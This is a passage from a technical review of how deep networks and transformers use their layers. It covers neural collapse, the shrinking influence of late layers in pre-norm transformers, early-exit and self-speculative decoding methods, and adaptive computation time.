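Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, used this in a proof. They showed that, as residual classifiers become deeper, the solutions with the lowest combined loss and weight-decay penalty come closer to full collapse in the last layer. The proof depends on splitting a change into many small steps, which costs almost nothing if each block has one weight matrix. With two matrices per block, as in the MLPs of a transformer, the saving is much smaller, and the proof needs weaker weight decay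 in deeper networks. For the doubling example, the sums of squared weights are:

| Blocks sharing the work | One weight per block | Two weights per block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.66 |
| 32 | 0.015 | 1.40 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.39 |

So weight decay still favours sharing in transformers, but less strongly than the one-weight example suggests.

The proof also covers earlier layers, but only a fixed number of them counted back from the top. In a very deep network, it could guarantee near-collapse in the last ten layers but not in the hundreds below them. The minimal depth hypothesis, by contrast, predicts separability in all layers beyond a fixed number from the bottom. Súkeník and colleagues say that explaining collapse in a constant fraction of the layers would need a different approach.

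Depth can also work against full collapse. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied a simplified classifier made of a chain of matrices, with no skip connections and no weight decay. Full collapse with K classes uses K − 1 directions equally. A solution that uses only r directions can produce larger scores from weights of the same size, by a factor of

((K − 1) / r)^(L/2)

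With ten classes, two directions and L = 4, the factor is about 20. Training can therefore favour low-rank solutions even though they separate the classes by smaller angles.

As training continues in this model, all the matrices approach the same relative strengths, so every layer contributes equally and none is idle, even when the rank is low. Garrod and colleagues also added several fully connected layers to the end of a ResNet-20. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding more of these layers lowered the rank of the network's average scores, while widening them generally raised it. They suggest that skip connections may be one reason full collapse remains common in practice.

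### Language models don't have separable classes

If we treat each possible next token as a class, language modelling violates all the usual conditions for neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four: few classes compared with the width of the network, equal numbers of examples per class, unambiguous labels, and training that continues after the error reaches zero. In the children's stories used in the paper, more than half of the sequences began with "Once upon a time", but the next token was a comma only about three quarters of the time. No layer can separate these cases by class, because their contexts are identical.

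Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on these stories, which contained 29,233 distinct tokens. States that preceded the same token clustered more tightly in larger models, after more training and with stronger weight decay, but they did not fully collapse. Wu and Papyan measured only the top layer and left intermediate layers to future work.

Large pretrained models are also far from collapse. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) grouped the states just below the top layer of 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models by the token that came next. Differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79 to 91% of the variation in 13 of the models, and 69% in GPT-2 XL. Some of this variation is unavoidable. If one context makes "the" 90% likely and another makes it 50% likely, their states must differ, because the same unembedding converts both into predictions.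 More training didn't remove the variation within groups. In the Pythia models, the share of variation that lay between broad groups of tokens peaked in the first thousand steps, fell by mid-training, and partly recovered in four of the six sizes.

Low-rank bias may only partly carry over to transformers. In a transformer tested in *InRank* (2023), the changes to the MLP weights during training were clearly low-rank, but the changes to the attention weights were not.

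The ε-effective depth is uninformative for ordinary text. No layer gets close to 1% error on the next token, so every language model would score its full number of layers by default. Comparing each layer's prediction with the model's final prediction instead would give the settling layer. Under the minimal depth hypothesis, deeper models should then settle at about the same layer number as shallower ones.

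The available evidence suggests the opposite. In the Qwen2.5 comparisons by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, the larger models spread their computation over more layers, though they were also wider. Adding layers also still improves language models, whereas it had stopped improving the CIFAR10 classifiers. The hypothesis is more likely to hold when a deep model trains for a long time on a narrow task with few possible answers. The family puzzles are the closest example, since full fine-tuning on them made answers readable in earlier layers.

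## Why do late layers in pre-norm transformers change so little?

Late layers in a pre-norm transformer change the residual stream little, mainly because the stream is already large when they add to it. This is true before training begins. Training also matters, because models with the same architecture and nearly the same loss can differ in how much their late layers change the stream.

### A stream that keeps growing

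De and Smith's argument about normalised blocks applies here too, because layers add updates of similar size to a stream that no layer scales back down. Suppose the stream starts with a norm (length) of 1, and every layer adds a vector of norm 1 in an unrelated direction. The stream then has a norm of √l just before layer l, and

relative contribution of layer l = 1/√l

As the residual stream grows with depth, each block's output gets smaller relative to it, falling from 0.5 times the stream's size at layer 4 to 0.125 times at layer 64. The block at layer 4 turns the stream by about 27 degrees, and the block at layer 64 turns it by about 7. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same growth for pre-norm transformers and concludes that blocks near the output affect the stream much less.

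Training could compensate by making layer 64's updates eight times as long. Csordás and colleagues point out that this would require larger weights, which weight decay discourages. But *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that models can instead increase the trained scaling factors that multiply the output of each normalisation step. The longer updates then make the stream grow even faster. If all 64 layers kept a relative contribution of 0.5, the stream would end up more than 1,200 times as long as it started.

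Real models only partly match the simple 1/√l formula. In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that each layer's relative contribution was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Steady growth can't explain the drop, since 1/√l falls only from 0.160 at layer 39 to 0.156 at layer 41. In Qwen 3 32B, which is also pre-norm, late layers contributed more than early ones.

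### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame pre-norm for the weakness of late layers. Their argument concerns how much a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. Normalisation divides the input by σ, the standard deviation of the stream's entries, so the same small change has less effect on a layer when the stream is large. For the gradient through the whole network, they derive the limit

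‖gradient‖ ≤ product over all layers of (1 + A/σ(l) + B/σ(l)²)

where A and B are constants. They show that σ² grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. In the exponential case, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product levels off, however many layers follow. Sun and colleagues conclude that very deep layers do almost nothing to the stream.

The exponential case, however, is hard to reconcile with idle late layers. If every update has a norm of 1, the stream's norm can't exceed l + 1 after l layers, even if all the updates point the same way. Exponential growth therefore requires late layers to add larger and larger updates. Without exponential growth, the product keeps growing and the theorem no longer implies that late layers become idle. Layers with updates of constant size still gradually become less sensitive to their input, but this is a weaker claim.

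Their experiments are more convincing than the theorem. They trained two LLaMA models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any single layer after the first hardly affected accuracy on ARC-Easy. In the post-norm model, which normalises the stream itself after every update, only the early layers were dispensable. Models this small have little accuracy to lose on such questions, but the difference between the two is good evidence that the position of the normalisation matters.

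The variance also grows during training. In a 130-million-parameter pre-norm model, the variance in deep layers rose mainly after the first 2,000 training steps and reached about 175 in the last layer. Starting with smaller weights did not prevent this rise.

### Layer-norm scaling

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues multiply the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. This kept the final variance to about 25 and lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76 in a model with 130 million parameters and from 17.02 to 15.71 in one with 1 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens ended with a loss of 2.50 instead of 2.69. In the smallest model, removing late layers did more damage with the scaling than without it, which suggests that those layers had become more useful.

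The scaling makes late layers' updates smaller, so it isn't obvious why it should help them. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, layer 64 in the simple example adds a vector of norm 0.125 to a stream of norm 2.4. Its relative contribution is 0.05, compared with 0.125 without the scaling. Any benefit to late layers must therefore come from what they learn during training.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found the opposite effect in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on about 200 and 400 billion tokens respectively. At both sizes, layer-norm scaling moved computation to earlier layers, and tuned-lens predictions came close to the final ones after fewer layers. The larger model's loss was 1.97 with scaling and 1.96 without. The study suggests that the method's benefits fade in larger models, but this doesn't fit well with Sun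 and colleagues' result at 7 billion parameters. Training length may explain the difference better, since Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model was trained on only a twentieth as many tokens as the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

### Growing a model from the middle

The same study's main experiment changed how the models were built but not their final architecture. In a method called MIDAS, training starts with a four-layer model. At each later stage, the researchers copy four layers and insert the copies into the middle, until the 1.7-billion-parameter model has all 24 layers. Their own variant, LIDAS, copies the four layers closest to the exact centre. Both methods need about 77% of the usual training computation.

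Held-out loss was nearly the same for the ordinary model (1.96) and the grown models, MIDAS (1.97) and LIDAS (1.96), but the models used their layers differently. On a variable-tracking task, tuned-lens predictions from the ordinary model came close to their final accuracy by layer 18, while those from the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores, a measure from Csordás and colleagues of how much late layers affect later tokens. They were more accurate on maths word problems too, with MIDAS at 16.1% and LIDAS at 18.6%, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model.

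This comes close to a direct test of whether training favors settling answers at a particular depth. The models have the same architecture and fit the data about equally well, and ordinary training produced the one whose answers were readable earlier. Pre-norm alone therefore doesn't determine how much late layers do.

But the result doesn't show that gradient descent favors shallow solutions, because the grown models also had a different starting point at each stage. New layers always go into the middle, so from an early stage onward the same top layers produce the output, and they learn to do so while the network is still shallow. An ordinary model starts with all 24 layers randomly initialized, which puts the late layers at a disadvantage from the beginning. The results for the 360-million-parameter models were also less clear. On the multi-step questions in MQuAKE, MIDAS had a higher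 depth score than the ordinary model, but LIDAS did not.

### Other ways to connect the layers

If the growing sum is the problem, replacing it should give late layers more influence. *DEPTHBENCH* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten designs with about 400 million parameters each, using narrower models when there were more layers. It tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

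Hyper-connections and full attention residuals benefited most clearly from extra depth. Hyper-connections carry four parallel streams, and the model learns how each layer should read from, write to and mix them. Full attention residuals replace the running sum with a weighted average of the token's embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs, with weights that depend on the token. Because this is an average, adding layers doesn't by itself make it grow.

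To test whether late layers mattered, Wang and colleagues took pairs of layers from the last three quarters of the 32-layer models. They counted how often skipping the earlier layer changed the later layer's update by more than 45%, and how often swapping the two changed the loss by more than 15%.

| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong effect of skipping | Strong effect of swapping |
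|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

Late layers depended on one another much more in models with hyper-connections or attention residuals than in pre-norm models. Both newer designs also improved with depth, while the pre-norm models got slightly worse. Under the logit lens, early states were further from the final prediction with hyper-connections than in the pre-norm model. This suggests that models with hyper-connections settle their answers later, although reading their states with the lens required adding the four streams together. At 1.6 billion parameters, depth still helped models with attention residuals but no longer clearly helped those with hyper-connections.

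The comparison also includes two designs, DeepNorm and KEEL, that normalise the stream after every update. The stream can't keep growing in these models, yet their late layers showed no stronger effects than the pre-norm model's. This is probably because both designs multiply the old stream by a constant before adding the update. With 32 layers, the constant is 2.8 for DeepNorm and 64 for most of KEEL, so each new update is again small compared with the existing stream. The size of the update relative to the stream seems to matter more than the stream's growth.

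Late layers are also of some use in ordinary pre-norm models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports experiments with up to 512 layers, in which pre-norm models kept improving with depth up to 256 layers, while models with layer-norm scaling got worse beyond 96.

### Does weight decay hold late layers back?

If Csordás and colleagues are right, stronger weight decay should make it harder for late layers to keep up. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), Muhtar, Song and colleagues varied weight decay in 16-layer models with 1.2 billion parameters. They counted a layer as useful if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10%. Their causal score measures how much skipping a layer changes the updates of later layers, averaged over the network.

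| Weight decay | Perplexity | Causal score | Useful layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 0.26 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.31 | 13 |
| 1 | 15.55 | 0.20 | 11 |
| 3 | 773.42 | 0.03 | 10 |

Moderate weight decay improved the models and slightly increased their use of depth. The gain was only one useful layer out of 16, so the evidence for a benefit is weak, but there is no sign of harm at 0.1, the strength Wang and colleagues also used. The simple example suggests why. If weight decay halves every layer's updates, layer 64's relative contribution barely changes, from 0.125 to 0.122, because the stream it adds to also shrinks. Weight decay would hold late layers back only if they needed larger weights than the others.

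Muhtar and colleagues also trained models of different depths but the same width. The number of useful layers rose from 13 of 16 to 15 of 24 and 18 of 32, so these models didn't simply stop using new layers beyond some fixed depth. But the share of useful layers fell, as we would expect from the growing stream.

### Does the training objective matter?

Csordás and colleagues found that their small arithmetic models used more layers on the answers when the training loss left out the questions, whose numbers were unpredictable. They ran this comparison on two designs with 244 million parameters, an ordinary transformer and MoEUT. MoEUT runs the same group of layers repeatedly, so a skill learned in an early layer is also available later in the pass.

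When the ordinary transformer had to predict the questions, it made little use of the second half of its layers, much like the large language models. MoEUT used its later layers whether or not it had to. On problems longer than those in training, not training the models to predict the questions raised accuracy from 41% to 48% for the ordinary transformer and from 36% to 63% for MoEUT.

The loss can change how a model uses its depth even when the architecture stays the same, though the evidence about depth comes from only four examples. But when Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, leaving the questions out of the loss had no visible effect, which suggests that the pattern is hard to undo once pretraining establishes it.

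*From Words to Amino Acids* examined 26 protein language models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, some fill in hidden ones, and others use diffusion, which reconstructs a corrupted sequence in steps. Under all three objectives, late layers mostly made small refinements. In many models, the top prediction in early layers already agreed fairly well with the final one, while the KL divergence fell mainly in later layers. Agreement is easier to reach than in ordinary language models because there are only about 20 amino acids to choose from.

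The main exception was ESM3, which learns from both the sequence and the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its ability to predict the effects of mutations barely improved until after the first 60% of its layers. In those early layers, its internal states were very similar whether it received a protein's sequence or its structure, but they diverged later. The researchers suggest that the early layers mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form. If so, the type of input can also shift useful computation to later layers.

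The pattern therefore doesn't depend on predicting text from left to right. But the study can't rule out an effect of the objective, because all three objectives reward accurate probabilities for missing tokens. The families also differ in training data and architecture.

### Small updates and early settling

An update that is small relative to the residual stream can still change the answer. The final normalisation divides all the scores by the same number, so it doesn't affect which token ranks first. An update of norm 1 can therefore shift the gap between the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" by as much at layer 64 as at layer 4. Late reversals are less common, usually because the gap has had more time to grow.

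We can estimate how early answers would settle from this effect alone. Suppose only two tokens compete, they start level, and each layer shifts the gap between them by a random amount of similar size. By the arcsine law for random walks, the last change of leader in a deep network would fall in the first quarter of the layers in about a third of cases, and in the last quarter in another third. Half of the answers would settle before the midpoint, even without training or any reward for settling early.

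Trained models mostly settle later than the random example, usually in the last quarter of the layers when read with the logit lens. The comparison is rough, because competition among more than two tokens would delay settling in the random example too, and the lens can miss answers that are present in another form. Still, it gives no reason to think that training makes answers settle earlier than the architecture alone would.

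The architecture is probably the main reason late updates are relatively small. It explains less about where answers settle, since grown and ordinary models share the same design but settle answers at different layers. The grown models are also the best evidence here that ordinary training favours earlier answers, but the late layers' weak starting position could explain that without a general preference for less computation. None of these experiments measured the settling layer on ordinary text while changing only the residual design or only the training method, so we can't tell how much of early settling each one causes.

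## How does early exit turn early settling into saved computation?

Early exit stops a forward pass at an intermediate layer once a test suggests that the answer has settled. In 2022 this let a small summarisation and translation model skip most of its decoder layers. Early exit saves much less computation in larger and more recent language models, and researchers usually have to train the intermediate layers to make predictions before a pass can stop there.

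### The saving on paper

Suppose a model has 24 layers, 60% of tokens leave at layer 8, and the rest run through the whole stack. The average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 24 = 14.4 layers, a saving of 40%. Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, give the general formula. If a share p of tokens exits after a fraction r of the layers, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p(1 − r))

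which is 1.67 in this example.

The formula leaves out the compute needed to decide when to stop. A confidence check usually multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which is large in models with big vocabularies. In Llama-3.1-8B it holds 6.5% of the weights, more than two of the 32 layers combined. Suppose a check takes half as much compute as a layer, and the 24-layer model runs one after every layer except the last. Early tokens then need 8 checks and late ones need 23, for an average of 14. This raises the average compute per token to the equivalent of 21.4 layers and reduces the saving from 40% to 11%. Checking only after layer 8 would keep the saving at 38%.

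A second problem with early exit is that later tokens attend to the states of earlier tokens at every layer, but a token that exits at layer 8 has no states above that layer.

### Confident Adaptive Language Modeling

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, proposed a method, CALM, that deals with both problems. They tested it on a version of T5, a model with an encoder that reads the input and an eight-layer decoder that writes the output. Only the decoder could exit early. After each layer, it computed a confidence score between 0 and 1 and skipped the remaining layers if the score reached a threshold.

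"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" compared three scores for deciding when to exit. The softmax response is the probability of the top token minus that of the runner-up. State saturation is the cosine similarity between the token's states before and after the latest layer. The third score comes from a small linear classifier trained, with the rest of the model frozen, to predict whether a layer's top token matches the final one. All three only estimate whether the answer has settled. High state saturation, for example, means only that the latest layer barely changed the state, and the next layer might change it a lot.

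A wrong token near the start of a text does more damage than one near the end, because more text follows it. CALM therefore starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it:

threshold at token t = 0.9λ + 0.1 · e^(−τt/N)

Here λ sets the overall level, τ sets how fast the threshold falls, and N is the maximum length of the output. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the first token to 0.72 at the last. With a constant threshold, lowering it slightly to allow more exits could cut the similarity to the full model's text by more than 10 points. The falling threshold gave usable settings between those two levels of similarity.

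CALM fills in the missing states by copying the token's last computed state to the skipped layers. Each skipped layer then computes its own keys and values from the copy, so later tokens can attend to them. To test the copying separately, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle that stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the full model's, so any loss of quality had to come from the copying. On news summaries, the ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, was 38.24, compared with 38.32 for the full model. When they instead copied the keys and values of the exit layer, the score dropped to 23.02. The small loss from copying the state fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that late layers contribute little to later tokens.

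The oracle used only 1.53 of the eight layers on average. This is lower than the average settling layer would be, because the oracle stops at the first match even if later layers would have changed the prediction again.

### Putting a limit on the loss of quality

The remaining choice is λ. The user sets a tolerance δ, either for how much the text may differ from the full model's text or for how much worse it may score against reference answers. CALM starts with the strictest threshold, runs the model on a set of calibration prompts, and lowers the threshold step by step for as long as a statistical test allows. In its simplest form, the test calculates

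p = exp( −2n(δ − E)² )

where n is the number of prompts and E is the average loss measured on them (p is 1 if E is above δ). A threshold passes if p is at most 0.05. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.10, an average loss of 0.06 passes with p = 0.04, but 0.07 fails with p = 0.17. The search ends at the first failure, which keeps the error rate at 5% however many thresholds it tries. In practice, Schuster and colleagues used a tighter version of the test.

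The guarantee covers the average loss on new prompts of the same kind, with at least 95% probability over the choice of calibration prompts. An individual summary can still be much worse than the full model's, and the guarantee no longer holds if users send different kinds of text.

With the softmax response and a tolerance defined by reference answers, the results were:

| Task | Average layers, tolerance 0.02 | Speed-up | Average layers, tolerance 0.05 | Speed-up |
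|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.75 | 1.96× | 1.73 | 3.53× |
| English to French (WMT) | 3.19 | 2.10× | 1.96 | 2.73× |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 1.65 | 1.63× | 1.65 | 1.63× |

Running fewer layers sometimes took more computation. On the summaries, the decoder performed about twice as many operations as usual while averaging 1.73 layers, because each check involved the whole vocabulary. The output still arrived sooner because the next layer could start while the check was running. With the exit classifier, which needs much less computation, the decoder averaged 2.30 layers and reduced operations by a factor of 1.25, but the speed-up was only 2.09×.

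These figures are also hard to apply to the decoder-only models in earlier sections, whose predictions usually settled in the last quarter of the layers. T5's encoder processed the whole input at full depth before the decoder started. The tasks were narrow, and Schuster and colleagues had trained every decoder layer to predict the next token.

### Losses at intermediate layers

That training replaces the usual loss with a weighted average over the layers:

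loss = Σ w(l) · loss(l), with w(l) = l / (1 + 2 + … + L)

In an eight-layer decoder, the first layer gets 1/36 of the weight and the last gets 8/36. This loss trains each layer to make a good prediction but, unlike a ponder cost, doesn't penalize running more layers.

The extra losses are necessary because ordinary training fits the unembedding only to states from the last layer. Elhoushi and colleagues measured how badly it reads other layers. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, perplexity on Wikipedia was 4.32 at the last layer and 1,900 at layer 16. Their method, LayerSkip, makes two changes to training. It randomly skips layers, with a probability that rises from zero at the first layer to, in this case, 10% at the last, so the output comes to depend less on late layers. It also adds a loss at intermediate layers, all of which share the final unembedding. The weight on layer 16 is about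 a fifth of the weight on the last layer, and each training step includes only some of the layers, in rotation. They continued training Llama 2 7B in this way on 52 billion tokens:

| Test | Last layer, original | Last layer, LayerSkip | Layer 16, original | Layer 16, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia perplexity | 4.32 | 4.30 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 57.0% | 56.6% | 31.5% | 43.8% |
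| MMLU accuracy | 46.0% | 43.1% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 58.5% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 11.8% |

Layer 16 became a usable language model, though it still recalled facts poorly on TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions without offering options. The last layer did only slightly worse on most of these tests. The original model didn't receive the extra 52 billion tokens, so some of the differences may come from the data. The drop at the last layer was larger in Llama 3 8B, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.5%.

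Training can put more weight on early predictions without making the final one worse. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a Gemma model that runs a block of nine layers twice and is trained with a loss after each pass. Raising the weight on the first loss from 0.01 to 0.30 increased accuracy after the first pass from 42.1% to 48.5%, while final accuracy stayed between 52.2% and 52.6%. But there are limits to how early a model can produce a useful answer. The thesis *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) trained T5-large with losses at every decoder layer, and its first few layers still scored almost zero on ROUGE-L.

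### Does the extra loss move the computation?

An intermediate loss could work in two ways. The early layers might already hold a good prediction in a form the unembedding can't decode, in which case training only has to change that form. Or training might move useful computation into those layers.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both in *Telescopic Language Models*. They trained 20-layer models with 200 million parameters. One version had losses only at layers 11, 16 and 20. Its perplexity was around 22 at layer 11 but 285 at layer 13, where the prediction goes through an unembedding trained only for layer 16. At layer 5 its perplexity was 1,412, and retraining just the unembedding for that layer lowered it to 177.

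In another version, each training step combined the full model's loss with the loss at one randomly chosen layer. Every layer then gave usable predictions, and perplexity at layer 5 was about 30 rather than 177. Measured by training loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, retraining the unembedding therefore closed slightly more than half of the gap at layer 5, and closing the rest required changing the layers themselves. The residual stream in these models widens partway up, which is unusual, so the proportions may differ in ordinary transformers.

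Full-depth perplexity was 14.99, compared with 13.98 for a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way. Making every layer readable raised the loss at the output by about 0.07 nats. If early answers take capacity away from the final one, ordinary training should somewhat discourage them.

### Drafts that the full model checks

CALM accepts the early answer as final, while self-speculative decoding uses it as a draft that the rest of the model checks. For example, a 32-layer model might draft four tokens, one after another, using its first 8 layers. It saves the states from layer 8 and then runs all four positions through the remaining 24 layers together. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from the full model's choice, and replaces that one with the full model's token. With greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, the output is the same as the full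 model's, apart from rounding.

If the first three drafts are right and the fourth is wrong, the model produces four tokens, each of which has gone through all 32 layers. This takes as much calculation as ordinary generation, but the model loads its weights less often. Drafting loads 8 layers four times and checking loads 24 layers once, for a total of 56 layer loads instead of 128. Loading weights from memory is often the slowest part of generating text, so this can more than double the speed. If the second draft is wrong, the same work produces only two tokens. Ordinary generation would produce those two tokens with 64 layer loads and half as much calculation.

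LayerSkip's results show why the check matters. When Llama 2 7B, after the extra training, wrote news summaries using only its first 8 layers, it was 3.7 times as fast as the ordinary model, but its ROUGE-2 score fell from 0.079 to 0.012. When the full model checked the drafted tokens, it accepted 69% of them, and the score was 0.078 with a 1.86× speed-up. A layer can predict most tokens correctly and still write very bad text by itself, because at that rate only about one in six runs of five tokens would be free of errors.

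*HiSpec* (2025) adds a check at a middle layer to reject bad drafts early, but the last layer still has to verify every output token. *SpecBound* (2026) also states that every output token in its method passes through all the layers. These methods therefore use early agreement to save time, but they don't show that the model could do without its late layers.

### Accepting exits in larger models

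Accepting early answers without a check can save computation as well as time, but recent attempts with larger models have had mixed results. The DREX study by Liu and colleagues used a LayerSkip version of Llama 2 13B, in which about half of the tokens exited after layer 15 of 40. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 26.4% to 21.6%. In their worst case, early exits lowered GSM8K accuracy by 33 points, whereas summarization scores fell little or not at all. Early exit does the most harm on tasks that also suffered when researchers deleted layers.

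Running many requests together, as commercial services do, creates another difficulty. If each token has a 90% chance of exiting early, all 16 tokens in a batch exit together only 19% of the time. The rest of the time, the computer has to load the upper layers anyway. DREX holds back the tokens that don't exit, then runs the upper layers once for the tokens collected over several steps. On summaries, it was 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast as the ordinary models. On Llama 2 70B, it was 2.2 times as fast when 90% of tokens exited a quarter of the way up, but the researchers simulated those exits because none of the real models they tested exits that often without a large loss of quality.

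*FlexEE* (Xie, Li and Kang, 2026) reduced the computation needed for each exit check by comparing only a shortlist of 30 or 80 likely tokens, taken from one earlier layer. It also set thresholds strict enough that at least 99% of exits agreed with the full model during calibration. Even with LayerSkip training, tokens in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B used an average of 22.8 to 26.2 of the 32 layers. The speed-up was at most 1.27× in the standard setting, but reached 3.16× when half of the weights had to come from slower memory. Strict thresholds make a model exit late, even when its middle layers have learned to predict the next token.

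In *River-LLM*, Shen and Zou (2026) estimated that Llama 3.2 1B could run 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K, with a 6% drop in accuracy, if checking when to exit and filling in the missing keys and values took no time. Their method achieved speedups of 1.53 to 2.16× in practice. Tokens that exit still go through the remaining layers, but in compressed copies that store each weight in 4 bits and run faster. These copies also supply the missing keys and values.

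### What models can skip without exit training

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested models that had received no such training. Their oracle compared each layer's scores for the whole vocabulary with the final scores and stopped when the cosine similarity between the two passed a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while losing at most about 5 points of accuracy.

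| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

These percentages understate how early the top token settles. For one coding prompt, Elhoushi and colleagues found that Llama 1 7B needed 23.45 of its 32 layers on average, so a perfect exit rule could have skipped about a quarter of them. Models can also rank in opposite orders under the two criteria. Gpt-oss-20B skips the most layers in this table, but its top token settled latest of the six models in Hu's logit-lens study. Wei and colleagues explain that the model's token scores as a whole stabilise early, while tokens with similar scores keep swapping ranks.

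They also compared checkpoints of Pythia-12B. Early in training, similarity to the final layer rose fairly evenly with depth. By the end of training, it stayed low across the middle layers and rose mainly near the top. Elhoushi and colleagues saw something similar when they trained 24-layer models from scratch on different amounts of data. More data improved perplexity at the last layer but made it much worse at layer 12, unless they added the intermediate losses.

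In these experiments the middle layers became worse places to stop, the opposite of what we would expect if ordinary training pushed models to have readable answers ready early. Part of the change may be in the format of the states, since retraining the unembedding recovered about half of the loss in the telescopic models. The unrecovered half suggests that ordinary training leaves useful work in the late layers that a different training objective could move to earlier ones.

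## What happens when training charges for computation?

Penalizing computation during training can make a network answer in fewer steps, but only if the penalty is strong enough and applies to the steps the network actually runs. The best evidence comes from looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times and can learn when to stop. With a weak penalty or none, these models tend to use nearly all the steps they are allowed.

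### A price for each step

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the idea for networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state from each item to the next. Such a network normally updates its state once per item. With Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), it can make several updates before moving on. After update n, an extra output called the halting unit gives a value h(n) between 0 and 1. The network stops once these values add up to at least 1 − ε:

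N = min{ n : h(1) + … + h(n) ≥ 1 − ε }

R = 1 − ( h(1) + … + h(N−1) )

loss = prediction loss + τ · (N + R)

The ponder cost is N + R, where N is the number of steps and R is the remainder. The weight τ sets how strongly training penalizes computation.

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, and ε is 0.01. The running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the network stops at step 3. The remainder is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the ponder cost is 3.2. The network's answer is the average of the three steps' outputs, weighted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

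Gradient descent can't lower N directly. N is a whole number, so a tiny change in a halting value usually leaves it as it was. Graves therefore treats N as a constant, and the gradient of the ponder cost comes only from the remainder. It is −1 for h(1) and h(2), and 0 for h(3). Training can reduce the cost only by raising the first two values, which may eventually remove the third step. If h(1) rises and h(2) stays at 0.5, this happens:

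| h(1) | Steps | Remainder | Ponder cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.48 | 3 | 0.02 | 3.02 |
| 0.49 | 2 | 0.51 | 2.51 |

The computation penalty falls by about half a step between the last two rows, but its gradient with respect to h(1) is −1 on both sides and does not reflect the drop. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots similar jumps.

The penalty τ also competes with the prediction loss. Raising h(1) moves weight from the last step's output to the first step's. Training makes this shift unless it would raise the prediction loss by more than τ per unit of weight. So if a third step lowers the loss by about 0.010 on most inputs, a τ of 0.009 would preserve it almost everywhere, and a τ of 0.011 would remove it almost everywhere. An extra step may also be useless until the network has learned to use it, and a high penalty could eliminate it before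 then.

*LT2* (2026) describes this problem in looped transformers, where small changes in the penalty on computation can switch a model from stopping every token after one loop to running every token for the maximum number of loops. The *LT2* models therefore use a fixed number of loops.

### What the price bought

Graves tested ACT on parity, the task of determining whether a list of up to 64 ones and minus ones contains an odd number of ones. Without ACT, a small network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and τ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%.

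The size of the penalty on computation affected how the network solved the problem. With intermediate penalties, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of bits. When the penalty was too large, the network used about the same number of steps for every list and made more errors on the long ones. With some of the smallest penalties, the number of steps rose sharply for lists longer than about 32 bits, which suggests an inefficient method.

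Addition gives a cleaner comparison because the networks solved it perfectly at every computation penalty Graves tried. Networks with the highest penalties used close to one step per digit, which is what efficient long addition should need, so here the penalty had the effect a speed prior would have.

On Wikipedia text, ACT barely changed accuracy. The networks took more steps at spaces and punctuation, where a new word or clause was about to begin, but not on random ID numbers. Those digits are very hard to predict, but more computation can't help. The number of steps therefore tracked how useful extra computation was, which isn't always the same as how hard the text was to predict.

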